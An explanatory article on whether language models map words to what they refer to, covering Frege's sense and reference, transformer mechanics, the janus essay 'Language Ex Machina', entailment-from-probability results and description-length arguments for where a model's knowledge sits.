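# Whether language models resolve words into what they are about, and where that knowledge sits

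## Signs, referents and the claim about the interpreter

"The last ferry to Dover had gone, so Anna slept in Calais." Most adults understand this sentence at once, using facts it doesn't state. Dover and Calais are ports on opposite sides of a strait, Dover in England and Calais in France. Ferries carry passengers across on a timetable, and after the last one nobody sails until morning. Here "gone" means that the ship had left the harbour, though a ship can also be gone because it sank. Anna had hoped to wake up in England.

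Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also handle such sentences. Given the sentence and asked which country Anna woke up in, a current chatbot will answer France. According to one view, a program can predict text about things outside the text only if it contains a mapping from words to what they stand for, and this mapping belongs to the interpreter, not to the words. An interpreter is whatever turns signs into something richer than the signs, which for a language model is the trained network. The view draws on the philosophy of language and on information theory, and since the early 2020s researchers have tested parts of it by measuring and altering what happens inside networks.

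### Sign, sense and referent

A sign is a word, name or other expression, taken as a mark that can stand for something. Its referent is the thing in the world that it stands for. For example, "Calais" is a six-letter sign whose referent is a town with a harbour.

The German logician Gottlob Frege argued in 1892 that these two notions are not enough. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to the planet Venus. If a name contributed only its referent to a sentence, "the morning star is the evening star" would be no more informative than "the morning star is the morning star", yet it reports a discovery in astronomy. Frege concluded that an expression also has a sense, which is the way it presents its referent. In his geometrical example, three lines a, b and c cross at a single point, so "the intersection of a and b" and "the intersection of b and c" have the same referent, but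 a person could find the point using one description without noticing that the other also fits it.

According to the lecture notes *Frege's theory of sense*, Frege held that a person can understand an expression without knowing its reference. Any English speaker understands "the oldest person now living in Calais", but few could say who that is.

Discussions of language models often run together three questions that these distinctions help to keep apart.

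- Does the model hold an internal mapping, that is, a systematic link from expressions to internal states that stand for entities and situations? If it does, then "Calais" and "the French port opposite Dover" should lead to states with something in common, and a change to those states should change the model's answers under both descriptions. Experiments can bear on this directly.
- Does the mapping amount to reference? A network might contain an accurate plan of a town and still have no connection to the town. Philosophers use the word grounding for whatever makes that connection, and they disagree about whether training on text can provide it.
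- Where does the mapping sit? It might occupy a few identifiable components of the network or spread through all of them.

The answers can differ. A model trained on a long series of fantasy novels could hold a detailed map of a kingdom that never existed, and researchers might even find the part of the network that holds it, although the names on the map refer to nothing. Some philosophers think that a name refers because of a chain of use that leads back to the thing itself. On their view, a speaker who has almost everything wrong about Calais can still talk about Calais, and a model could perhaps refer to things with very little mapping.

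### How a language model predicts

Before a model processes a text, a separate program splits the text into tokens, which are common words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed list. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a list of 50,257 tokens. A frequent word is usually one token. A rarer place name may be split into two or three fragments, and whatever the network has stored about the place must then be linked to the combination of fragments, because the fragments also occur in unrelated words.

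From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every entry on the list as the next token. To write text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. To train the model, the developers use text that already exists, so the actual next token is known, and they score each prediction by its loss:

loss in bits = −log2 (probability that the model gave to the actual token)

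A model's loss on a token is 1 bit if it gave that token a probability of one half, 2 bits if it gave it a quarter, and zero if it was certain of it. Suppose the text has reached "so Anna slept in" and the next token is "Calais" (treated here as one token). A model that has learned only that town names tend to follow "slept in" might spread its probability evenly over a thousand towns, for a loss of about 10 bits. Another model, which has some link between ferries to Dover and the ports they leave from, might give "Calais" a probability of 0.4, for a loss of about 1.3 bits. The figures are invented, but they show how knowing the geography could reduce the loss on this one token, here by about 8.6 bits. The argument that prediction forces a model to represent things outside the text starts from differences of this kind.

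The losses on a text's tokens add up to −log2 of the probability that the model gives the whole text, because that probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities. The loss cannot fall to zero on average, since writers are not fully predictable. If P is the true distribution of the next token and Q is the model's, the expected loss is H(P) + D(P‖Q). The entropy H(P) is the uncertainty that a perfect predictor would still have. D(P‖Q), which is never negative, is the extra loss from the model's errors and the only term that training can reduce.

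Training changes the weights, the numbers that determine how the network computes. After each batch of text, an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. Once training ends, the weights stay the same for every text. Activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular input, so they change with each text. The knowledge that Calais is in France must come from the weights, since Anna's sentence does not supply it. The information that Anna is stuck there tonight can only be in the activations, because she did not exist before someone wrote the sentence.

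Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. Each token first selects a vector, a list of numbers that training has assigned to it; in the largest version of GPT-2 the vector has 1,600 entries. A running vector of this length then passes through all the layers at each token position. Researchers call it the residual stream, because every layer reads from it and adds its own result to it, and nothing overwrites it wholesale. Each of the 48 blocks in that model performs two updates on the stream x:

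x ← x + attention(x)

x ← x + feed-forward(x)

Only attention layers move information between positions. At each position, the layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from the stream. It compares the query at the current position with the key at that position and each earlier one, by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing. It then turns these scores into proportions that add up to one, and uses them to mix the value vectors. Information about "Dover" and "ferry" can therefore reach the position of the word "in", where the model has to predict the name of a town.

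Feed-forward layers work on each position separately. A first set of weights compares the stream with several thousand patterns, and a second set determines the vector that each matching pattern contributes. These layers are therefore an obvious place to look for stored associations, and in GPT-2 they hold twice as many weights as the attention layers. After the last block, the network compares the final vector with a vector for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Newer models vary these parts, and many replace each feed-forward layer with a set of alternatives, using only a few of them for any one token.

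The claim about the interpreter concerns what the network contributes when its input doesn't contain the facts. An application built on the model can supply some of the missing facts as text by feeding it documents or search results. In *How to Do Things with Deep Learning Code*, Hua and Raley (2023) mapped the published code of GPT-2 and distinguished the model's code from that of applications built on it, such as the text adventure game AI Dungeon.

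### "Language Ex Machina"

*Language Ex Machina* (2023) states that claim compactly. Code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, generated nearly all of the essay. The essay's pseudonymous editor, janus, has described this model as the GPT-3.5 base model, meaning one without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The prompt was little more than the first heading, "Natural Language as Executable Code". janus steered the text by selecting among the model's continuations in a tool called Loom, and made occasional small edits. The essay appeared on the forum LessWrong on 15 January 2023, and janus dated the writing to about a year earlier.

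Its argument begins with computers. A program is a sequence of symbols, and for a long time only people could carry out such sequences. The automatic computer was an interpreter that could run without a person. The essay argues that if a machine is to carry out what the symbols refer to, "the binding of those symbols to their referents" must also happen automatically. It treats a text in ordinary language as a kind of compressed information, which an interpreter decompresses into "an image of the signified".

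The essay later adds that a text can never be a full copy of what it describes, because a language has a limited stock of symbols and the world has no such limit. Two people can talk about the same thing because each has a model of it, and the conversation changes both models in the same way. On this account, a single word is compact but decodes into a large pattern of neural activity. Some information is lost in the process, and the essay uses this loss to explain why language models produce surreal and partly false text.

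The essay's most useful argument, in a note halfway through, is that most of the meaningful inputs a model could receive never occurred in its training text, so simple correlation cannot explain its predictions. This rules out a table of memorised passages, but not a large collection of correlations between smaller pieces, such as the tendency of "ferry", "Dover" and "Calais" to occur near one another. Much of the dispute over language models is about how much such a collection could explain. The second half of the essay adds little on this point. It drifts into a staged exchange between an "analyst" and an automaton, contains unfinished notes, and ends with a retelling of the Tower of Babel.

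The essay moves too quickly from programs to language. When a programmer writes an instruction to add two numbers, the instruction stands for an operation that the machine itself performs, so the link between them is complete inside the machine. The town of Calais is not part of the computer, so a machine could only automate a link from the name to some internal state that stands for the town. The essay's own word "image" fits this better than "referents" does. The argument, if it works, therefore supports an internal mapping and leaves the question of reference open. The essay's comparison of the interpreter to a compiler has the same gap.

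The essay is not an authoritative source. By janus's own account, not everything in it is true, and most of its links lead nowhere. Readers on LessWrong also found fabricated quotations, including one attributed to Richard Feynman. The essay contains clear technical errors too. For example, it calls the number of words that the network can output at each step astronomical, but the token lists of OpenAI's models at the time had about fifty thousand entries. One commenter cited the paragraph containing the binding claim as an example of the essay's faults, accepting its first sentence but calling the rest "fog". Others replied that the essay makes sense to a patient reader.

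The commenter has a point about the wording, but the idea still holds when stated more plainly. If a system's output reliably depends on facts that its input does not contain, the system must have those facts in some form. That is hard to deny, but what form they take is an open question. The fact that a language model wrote the paragraph is not further evidence for the idea, because a network that had only absorbed how people write about machines and meaning could have produced the same words.

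### The record and the jukebox

The question of whether meaning lies in a message or in whatever decodes it is older than language models, and Douglas Hofstadter devoted a chapter of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) to it. His main example is the gramophone record. In a passage quoted by the educational website Serendip Studio, he says that a record contains the same information as a piece of music because there are record players that can convert its grooves into sound. He calls the record an information-bearer and the player an information-revealer. In the dialogue before the chapter, a jukebox has one record and several record players, and each player produces a different melody from the same grooves. If all messages were like that, each observer could bring a different meaning to the same message, and the meaning would have no single location.

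On this "jukebox" theory, all of a message's meaning comes from the decoder. Hofstadter resisted it, partly because it leads to a regress. If every message needed another message explaining how to read it, no one could ever start reading. People can start because a brain is a physical object that runs without instructions. The same is true of a neural network, whose arithmetic needs no instructions beyond the hardware. He argued that at least some messages have a meaning that any sufficiently intelligent reader would recover. He conjectured, according to the course notes for MIT OpenCourseWare's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (2007), that meaning belongs to an object to the extent that the object acts on intelligence in a predictable way.

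The twelve words about Anna do poorly on that test, because a brilliant reader from another planet could not work out from them alone which side of the water Calais is on. In a very large body of text, timetables, guidebooks and news reports about strikes at the port constrain one another, and together they may determine much of the map of the Channel for any reader able to work through them. A model trained only on text gets its weights from such a body of text. The claim that the knowledge belongs to the interpreter and not to the words is therefore most plausible for the single text in front of the model, and much less plausible for the training text as a whole, from which the interpreter got that knowledge.

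## The argument that prediction requires a model of what text is about

Even if the timetables and guidebooks in a training set together determine where Calais is, a model could train on all of them without working it out. The usual reason for thinking that models do work such things out is that it helps them predict. In steps, the argument is:

1. People write most text about situations, whether real, remembered or invented.
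2. The situation affects which word comes next, even among texts whose last few words are identical.
3. A predictor that works out the situation from the earlier text can therefore reach a lower loss than one that does not.
4. Training changes the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss.
5. So a model that trains for long enough on enough text will come to contain states that stand for situations.

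Few people would dispute the first two steps. The third is arithmetic, and the fourth describes how training works. Most of the disagreement is about the fifth, because a model may never reach the lower loss, or may reach it in some other way.

### The key in the jar

Early in a story, Maya moves a key from a drawer to a jar. Two pages about dinner follow, and then comes the sentence "Maya went to fetch the key from the". Probability theory gives this formula for the next word:

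p(next | prefix) = Σ_w p(w | prefix) × p(next | w, prefix)

The prefix is the text so far, w is a world state (here, where the key is), and the sum runs over every world state the story might be describing. The first factor is the probability of a state given the text. The second is the probability of each next word if that state holds.

This example assumes that the writer will name the place where the key is. A model that uses only the last few words has no basis for preferring either place, so it gives "jar" a probability of 0.5, and its loss is 1 bit. A model that has tracked the key might give "jar" 0.95, leaving 0.05 for the chance that somebody put the key back during dinner. Its loss is about 0.07 bits if the next word is "jar" and 4.3 bits if it is "drawer". If those probabilities are accurate, its average loss over many such stories is about 0.29 bits, which is about 0.7 bits lower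 than the first model's.

Words like this are rare, though. If one token in a thousand depends on where somebody left something, tracking objects lowers the average loss by less than a thousandth of a bit per token. Training on trillions of tokens can still produce gains that small, but the model probably learns spelling, grammar and stock phrases first because they lower the loss more.

The states in the formula can be what a writer believes, whether or not it is true of the real world. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, use the same kind of sum, with w standing for the writer's beliefs. One of their examples is the text "We swung our swords. That was ever so long ago", which is more likely to come from the legendary Viking Ragnar Loðbrók than from someone reviewing a coffee maker on Reddit. If most writers on a subject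 share a mistake, a good predictor should predict it.

### Simulators, shadows and predictors

janus, the editor of *Language Ex Machina*, gave a widely read version of the argument in 2022, describing models like GPT as simulators. The comparison is with physics. Someone who had recorded what followed from every possible starting condition, an unlimited number of times, could predict anything by looking up frequencies. The laws of physics contain the same information in far less space, because events have regularities. On janus's account, a model that keeps lowering its loss moves towards the equivalent of such laws for text, and can then continue descriptions of situations that nobody has written about. janus also raised doubts about this. The text up to a given point usually omits most of what led the writer to the next word, and many different sets of laws could fit the training text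 equally well while disagreeing about cases outside it.

According to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever holds that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes of which the text is a shadow. An illustration often associated with Sutskever is a detective novel whose last word is the murderer's name. Following the alibis would help a model predict the name, but so would knowing the genre, since the culprit is seldom the person the police arrest early on. A correct guess about one novel is therefore weak evidence that the model followed the clues.

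Yudkowsky argues that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as 8633, 89, 97. The writer only had to multiply, but a model has to factorise 8633 to predict the 89. It can then get the 97 by division. Other text, such as the results section of a scientific paper, depends on events that its author did not control. An author may also have spent hours on a passage, while the model has to predict each token in a fixed number of steps. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if models learned to do it by thinking the way people do.

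The primes example also reveals a weakness in the argument, because a better prediction can exist without training finding a way to make it. Yudkowsky accepts that GPT will not factorise large numbers, so it has a high loss on those tokens. One reader objected that the post shows only that the training task is prediction, whereas its title is about what the trained models are.

### Simulating the text or the world

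People use the word "simulator" for two different claims, which a reader of janus's essay distinguished in the comments. The weaker claim is that the text grows step by step according to a rule the model supplies. By applying this rule repeatedly, a program can produce stories in which characters pursue plans and keys stay where people put them. The stronger claim is that the network represents the world itself, moves this representation forward in time and uses the result to predict the next word. The reader thought the stronger claim misinterpreted janus.

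Cleo Nardo's *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* (2023) draws a related distinction between "static GPT", the network that turns a prompt into probabilities, and "dynamic GPT", the system that results from sampling tokens and feeding them back in. The weaker claim is about the dynamic system and is nearly trivial, since any program that continues text has some rule for doing so. Step 5 is about the static network and does not require the full stronger claim, because a network could represent where the key is without simulating how the key got there.

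It can be hard to tell what a network represents from its output. Another reader gave GPT-3, a model from 2020, the first two moves of a chess game. It wrote a plausible continuation that soon differed from every game the reader could find online. But on Black's thirteenth move, it moved the queen to c8, which Black's own bishop still occupied. A network that tracked the board accurately would not have done that, but one that didn't track the board at all would probably have made an illegal move sooner.

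### What a perfect predictor could ignore

Even a perfect predictor would not need to represent every detail of the situation a text describes. It needs to distinguish two prefixes only if some later text is more probable after one than after the other. If everything in the universe, rulers included, had always been twice as large, people would have written the same books, so representing absolute size would not improve a model's predictions. But most details could still matter, because people can bring up almost anything later. The colour of Maya's key makes no difference to the next word, but it will matter if a neighbour asks what the key looks like.

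Low loss also does not show how a model arrives at its predictions. A transformer can use all the earlier text at every step, so it does not need to keep a running record of where the key is. It could wait until it has to predict the key's location, find the last sentence in which someone put the key somewhere, and copy the name of the container. This shortcut works in Maya's story but would fail if she later swapped the contents of the jar and a tin. A model could have another shortcut for swaps, but at some point a general method of tracking objects would be simpler than a collection of shortcuts. The loss alone does not determine where that point is.

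### Which world states?

A further problem is that the formula for the next word holds for many different lists of states. Nardo calls this the preferred decomposition problem and illustrates it with the prompt "Alice tosses a coin 100 times and the results were". Suppose a model puts 5% of its probability on a hundred heads and 5% on a hundred tails, and spreads the other 90% evenly over all possible sequences. The natural description lists three possible coins, one that is fair, one that always lands heads and one that always lands tails. Another description lists a single odd coin that produces each sequence with exactly these probabilities. A third lists 2^100 processes, each of which prints one fixed sequence, and the results so far rule out most of them. After ten heads in a row, all three descriptions give a probability of about 0.99 for another head.

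So being able to write a model's predictions as a weighted mixture of situations is no evidence that the model represents those situations. Nardo considers a pragmatic answer, on which the best decomposition is the one that most helps people understand and predict the model. On this view, if historians of the late Roman Republic are best at predicting a model's dialogue between Caesar and Cicero, it makes sense to say the model is simulating Caesar and Cicero. Nardo thinks this interpretation is wrong and that objective structure in the model should settle the matter, but does not work out how. One approach is to look inside the network, as researchers have done with the board-game model Othello-GPT and with networks trained on small random processes whose correct belief states can be calculated.

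John Wentworth and David Lorell approach a similar problem through communication in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* (2024). A listener, Alice, hears "and then the fox jumped" and updates her picture of the world, which they treat as a set of variables with probabilities. They define the meaning of the words as the values Alice gives to some of these variables when she hears them. A "magic box" in her head turns the words into these values, and a theory of meaning has to explain the box. On this definition, a word's meaning is very close to what an internal mapping links it to.

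Two facts limit which variables words can stand for. Children often learn a word from one or a few examples, so there cannot be many candidates. If every yes-or-no function of a million-bit visual input were a candidate, a child would need about 2^1,000,000 examples to find the right one. People also mostly understand one another, so the variables must have counterparts in other minds.

Wentworth and Lorell give conditions that guarantee such counterparts. The two minds must make the same predictions about new observations, and each must have a variable that accounts for the correlations between the observed features and can still be worked out with any one feature missing. For example, if the kind of flower explains why long petals tend to be wide, and any three of four measurements are enough to identify the kind, then the two minds' versions of "kind" carry nearly the same information.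 They tried this by running a clustering program twice, from different starting points, on measurements of about 150 irises. The group labels in each run carried about 1.57 bits of information, and knowing a flower's label in one run left only 0.22 bits of uncertainty about its label in the other.

If language models and people met these conditions, the choice of world states would be much less arbitrary. However, the theory does not yet cover minds whose predictions differ slightly, and both iris runs started from the same four measurements. Wentworth and Lorell also sketch an account of nouns and verbs, in which "teacup" stands for a cluster of shapes and "free fall" for a cluster of trajectories. They admit that this account has large gaps, including the question of which features a mind would use to compare shapes.

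### Reading entailment off probabilities

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen prove a narrower and more exact result about whether someone who knew only the probabilities of texts could work out which sentences entail which. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every state of the world where the first is true. "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat", but not the other way round.

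In the simplest case, speakers choose at random among the sentences that they believe. Write p(xy) for the probability that a text begins with sentence x followed by sentence y. Then x entails y if and only if

p(xy) = p(xx)

Everyone who says "John has at least two cats" also believes that he has at least one, so they are as likely to say "John has at least one cat" next as to repeat themselves. But some people who say "John has at least one cat" (x) believe that he has exactly one. They might repeat x but would never go on to say "John has at least two cats" (y), so p(xy) is lower than p(xx).

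People do not talk like this, so the main theorem assumes speakers who follow the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation, and try to be informative without wasting words. The probability that such a speaker produces a text in a given state is proportional to exp(α × information − cost). Here information is how much the text tells a listener about the state, α is the weight that the speaker gives to it, and cost is something like length. According to the theorem, x entails y exactly when

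p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

where $ marks the end of the text. Each side compares adding y with stopping. On the right, y only repeats what the speaker has just said, so it tells the listener nothing new. If the left side is equal, then y is just as redundant after x. A later erratum adds an exception, because the two sides can also be equal when x and y are rare sentences that nearly contradict each other.

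The theorem applies to an ideal model that gets every probability right. Merrill and colleagues calculate that estimating the probabilities by counting would require about 10^10 sentences of text for four-word sentences, about the size of GPT-3's training set, and about 10^17 for ten-word sentences. A neural network can estimate the probability of sentences that were not in its training data. But the test depends on p(yy), the probability that someone says the same thing twice in a row, and this happens so rarely that a model could be badly wrong about it with hardly any effect on its loss. A simple statistical model did distinguish entailed pairs from others better than chance in an artificial language with three world states and seven utterances.

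Someone could know every entailment between sentences about cats without knowing which animals the sentences were about. The theorem therefore supports the idea that prediction can teach a model how sentences are related in meaning, but it does not establish whether text alone can connect words to things, which is the question behind the thought experiment called the octopus test.

### The test on real models

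In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the equation on six families of models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. They used datasets of sentence pairs labeled for whether the first sentence entails the second. For each pair, they subtracted the logarithm of the equation's right side from the logarithm of its left side. In theory, the difference should be close to zero for entailed pairs and higher for other pairs.

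The scores separated the two groups better than chance, but in the opposite direction from the one expected. On the general datasets, entailed pairs scored higher than the others. This reversed effect was stronger in models that were better at predicting ordinary text. It also grew during the training of another model, Pythia-12b, rising sharply on three of the datasets at around a billion tokens. Leaving out contradictory pairs made little difference to the overall pattern. For pairs that depended on "and" or "or", however, the expected direction worked better.

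The researchers doubt the assumption that speakers avoid redundancy. They searched books, news, reviews and Wikipedia for sentences that the previous five sentences already entailed. These made up between about 0.2% of the text in Wikipedia and 1.9% in one collection of news articles, whereas Grice's ideal speakers would produce them at most about once in 100,000 sentences. Many were repetitions for emphasis, as when one reviewer complained of finding a lemon in a beer and added, "Not an orange- a lemon." Others were summaries or conclusions, such as a verdict at the end of a restaurant review.

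Repetition does not seem to explain the reversal. If speakers repeated themselves only in case the listener had missed something, a modified version of the test should have restored the original direction, but its result was also reversed. Conclusions may explain the reversal better, since people often give their reasons first and then state what follows. Merrill and colleagues admit that this explanation is incomplete because it does not predict the exceptions.

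These results give step 5 some support, because the better predictors were also more sensitive to which sentences follow from which. They don't confirm the theorem, which predicted an effect in the opposite direction. Some of the effect could also come from word overlap. The researchers controlled for sentence length, but an entailed sentence often shares words with the sentence that entails it, so a model could assign it a higher probability without representing anything about cats.

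## The description-length argument for knowledge in the interpreter

Another argument for knowledge in the interpreter uses description length, the number of bits it takes to specify something exactly. Anna's sentence, "The last ferry to Dover had gone, so Anna slept in Calais.", has 58 characters, counting spaces and punctuation, which is 464 bits at the usual 8 bits per character. From this sentence a reader can work out which country Anna is in, what language the hotel staff probably speak and why she didn't just walk home. But there are at most 2^464 possible messages of 464 bits, so such a message on its own cannot settle more than 464 independent yes-or-no questions with evenly balanced answers. If a reader could answer a thousand such questions correctly, at least 536 bits would have to come from the reader.

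Only correct answers count, because a decoder can fill gaps with guesses without any knowledge of Calais. A reader may also picture rain on the harbour and a hotel with a green door, but these details are guesses.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the cost of an interpreter

Kolmogorov complexity makes the argument exact. The complexity K_U(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a computer U print x and then stop. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than possible sequences of tosses. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program at least 10 bits shorter than the string. For Anna's night, x could be the correct answers to a fixed list of questions about it.

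Complexity depends on the computer, but the invariance theorem limits by how much:

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

Here c is the length of a program that makes U act as a different computer, V. The proof is that U prints x when given this program followed by V's shortest description of x. The same c works for every x.

Textbooks use the theorem to show that the choice of computer hardly matters for very long strings. The present argument depends on the constant c, which must be at least K_U(x) − K_V(x). If V prints an entire encyclopaedia whenever it reads the single bit 1, the encyclopaedia has a complexity of one bit on V, but nobody can make U act as V without supplying the encyclopaedia. Likewise, if the answers about Anna's night take a million bits on a bare computer and 464 bits on V, the short description works only because the interpreter is already in place, and the program that turns the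 bare computer into V is at least 999,536 bits long.

Using the theorem this way requires a lower bound on K_U(x), which mathematicians can seldom prove. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites Gregory Chaitin's theorem that any formal system has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, beyond which it cannot prove that a particular string is more complex. So nobody can prove that the answers about Anna need a million bits, and there might be a much shorter program that no one has found. In practice, researchers use codes whose length they can calculate, which give only upper bounds.

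### When a fact belongs in the model

One such code has two parts. The sender first describes a model H and then uses the model's probabilities to encode the data D:

total length = L(H) + L(D | H), where L(D | H) = −log2 P(D | H)

The second term is the model's total loss on the data. The principle of minimum description length is to choose the model that makes the sum of the two terms smallest. Storing a fact in the model lengthens the first term and may shorten the second, so a fact belongs in the model if storing it makes the sum smaller.

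Suppose a collection of texts mentions a person's birthplace, and without further knowledge 1,024 cities are equally likely. Encoding each mention then takes log2 1,024 = 10 bits. Storing the birthplace in the model takes about 40 bits once, 10 for the city and 30 for a key that identifies this entry among about a billion possible ones. After that, each mention needs almost no bits. The two methods use about the same number of bits at four mentions, and with twenty mentions storage saves about 200 − 40 = 160 bits. A birthplace that appears only once or twice should be left out of the model, because storing it would take more bits than it saves.

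Storing a fact saves less when general knowledge already narrows the possibilities. If the model can tell from the person's name that she is probably Portuguese, and this leaves 64 cities, each mention takes 6 bits to encode without the stored fact. Storing the fact takes 36 bits, so the break-even point rises to six mentions. Twenty mentions in a single biography count for about as much as one, because the model can copy the city from an earlier paragraph. The facts most worth storing are therefore those that many separate texts rely on and that nothing else in the model already implies.

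### Prompts as keys

A prompt, the text a user gives a model, can be very short compared with the ability it calls up. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) studied this in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* by having GPT-3 translate French into English. OpenAI had reported that GPT-3 translated much better when its prompt contained solved examples. Reynolds and McDonell argued that the examples mainly help the model locate a task it has already learned, whereas a common interpretation was that the model learned the task from the examples.

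The argument is roughly a count of bits. A few sentence pairs cannot contain the vocabulary and grammar of two languages. Matching 30,000 French words with 30,000 English ones alone takes about 400,000 bits, while ten sentence pairs contain a few hundred words.

So Reynolds and McDonell tried prompts without examples. The simplest was the label "French:", the sentence, and the label "English:". The two labels total 15 characters, or 120 bits. They scored the translations with BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. On the larger of two versions of GPT-3, this prompt scored 33.3, against 27.9 for OpenAI's format with ten examples. Adding one solved example to the simple prompt lowered its score to 27.6. They concluded from the outputs that the model was treating the example as part of a continuing story.

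The evidence has some weaknesses. On the smaller version, the simple prompt scored 23.5, below the 25.1 for OpenAI's format with ten examples. OpenAI had also reported 38.3 for the larger version with 64 examples. Reynolds and McDonell could not repeat that test, and none of their own prompts scored as high. They tested one language pair on one model. But a prompt with no examples could hardly have scored 33.3 if GPT-3 had been getting its knowledge of French from the examples.

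A prompt of this kind works like the key in the birthplace example. Picking one ability out of a million takes only 20 bits, however many bits the ability itself occupies. Reynolds and McDonell use the word "signifier" for a pattern that calls up a behaviour without explaining how to do it. A person's name can be a signifier, as when a user asks how Gandhi would have answered a moral question instead of listing criteria for the answer. Examples do carry new information if the model could not have been trained on the task before, as with a format the user has just invented.

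### What writers leave out

Writers also keep their messages short by leaving out what they expect readers to know. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, measured the effect in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. Phrases such as "my head" and "her head" occurred 18.9 million times, and the same phrases with "spleen" only about 47,000 times, although nearly everyone has one of each. "Murdered" occurred 2.8 million times and "breathed" about 725,000. Writers said that someone "was late" 15 times as often as they said that someone "was on time".

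Gordon and Van Durme call this reporting bias. They attribute it partly to Grice's principle that speakers should not waste words, and partly to the wish to be interesting. A program that takes text at face value can draw badly false conclusions. Cyc, a large hand-built knowledge base, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone in its records from that time was famous.

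Reporting bias supports the description-length argument, since writers can leave out the spleen only if readers already know about it. But it also limits what a model can learn, because a model trained only on text has to learn this common knowledge from writers who leave it out.

Facts that people leave unstated can still affect what they write. Gordon and Van Durme point to sentences such as "Both my legs hurt", which presupposes that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", which makes sense only if dropped glasses usually break. A fact can also be worth storing even if no text states it. Knowing that people have two legs makes "right" easier to predict after "She had hurt her left leg, so she stood on her". But some facts hardly affect what people write. How firmly to hold an egg is probably one of them, so storing it would do little to improve a model's text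 predictions.

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that the language models of the time could partly make up for the omissions. The models were better than earlier methods at judging how plausible common but unmentioned actions and properties were. They also overestimated very rare ones, amplifying the bias in their training text. Making models larger may not solve the problem. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) argues this for models trained on images with captions, and looks for kinds of information that speakers of every language leave out.

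### Tables, maps and strings

One objection is that the stored bits could all be about language. The birthplace calculation would give the same result if the person and the city did not exist, because it requires only that one string tends to follow another. A good model also stores spelling, idioms and standard contract phrases, because they let it encode text in fewer bits, and counting bits does not separate them from geography. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) defines the information a model absorbs as an improvement in predictive compression and explicitly excludes semantic information.

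A related objection is that a lookup table also holds bits. This is easy to answer for a table of whole passages, because a table of the entire training text takes as many bits as the text and so saves nothing. Blier and Ollivier (2018) illustrated this in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* with a network that learned to recognise handwritten digits. When they replaced the correct labels with random ones, ordinary training could still make the network memorise them. But when they used a training method that also counted the information in the weights, the total number of bits rose to that of guessing, and the weights held no information about the labels. No other code could have done much better, because the chance that any code saves more than 21 bits on random labels is less than one in a million.

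A table of facts is harder to dismiss, because a list of birthplaces, for example, does shorten the text. Such a list may be the shortest model there is, since one person's birthplace is little help in predicting another's. But many facts constrain one another. A thousand towns have 499,500 distances between them, and a table of those distances at 10 bits each takes about 5 million bits. A map that lists two coordinates for each town takes only 20,000 bits at the same precision, about 250 times fewer, and a short program can calculate the distances from it.

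A similar calculation applies to names. Suppose texts use five expressions for one woman, including her full name, a nickname and "the mayor", and rely on twenty facts about her. Storing every fact separately under every expression, at 40 bits each, would take the model 5 × 20 × 40 = 4,000 bits. It could instead link each expression to a single entry for her and attach the facts to that entry. Each link takes 60 bits, 30 to identify the expression and 30 to identify the entry, so the total is 5 × 60 + 20 × 40 = 1,100 bits. With only three expressions and two facts, separate storage would take slightly fewer bits, 240 against 260.

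A shared entry of this kind is a simple internal mapping. The calculation gives a reason to expect one for people and places that texts discuss often and under several names, but not for those mentioned only in passing. However, the calculation is about the shortest code, and a trained network may be nothing like it.

### Charging for the weights

Ordinary training lowers only the second part of the two-part code, the loss on the data, and doesn't count the bits in the network's weights. Taken at face value, those bits make networks look like terrible compressors. CIFAR10, one of Blier and Ollivier's datasets, has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, and a plain list of the labels takes 166,000 bits. A network with a million weights at 32 bits each takes 32 million bits, nearly 200 times as much, and that doesn't include the bits needed to encode the labels with it.

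Prequential coding, a method from statistics, avoids this problem by never sending the weights. Alice has the pictures and their labels, and Bob has only the pictures.

1. Both start with the same untrained network and the same training procedure, including the same random numbers.
2. Alice sends the first few labels uncompressed.
3. Both train the network on the labels sent so far, which gives them identical weights.
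4. Alice encodes the next batch of labels with the network's probabilities, so a label to which the network gave probability p costs −log2 p bits.
5. They repeat the last two steps until Bob has every label.

The total length is the sum of the network's losses on the labels, each measured before the network trains on that label. Blier and Ollivier obtained 45,300 bits for CIFAR10, about 27% of the length of the plain list. For a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, they needed 4,100 bits instead of 199,000. By the end, Bob also has the trained network, although Alice never sent him any of its weights.

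Blier and Ollivier measure the information in the weights as the prequential length minus the final network's loss on the same labels. This is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) makes explicit that the method assumes Alice and Bob already share the learning algorithm, but a description of the algorithm is short compared with millions of weights.

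This answers part of the objection. If a language model sees each training text once, its training losses add up to roughly the length of a prequential code for all of that text. A network that learns reusable facts early has a lower total, even though the total doesn't include the length of a description of its weights. But the network could still store those facts wastefully, for example as five separate entries for the mayor.

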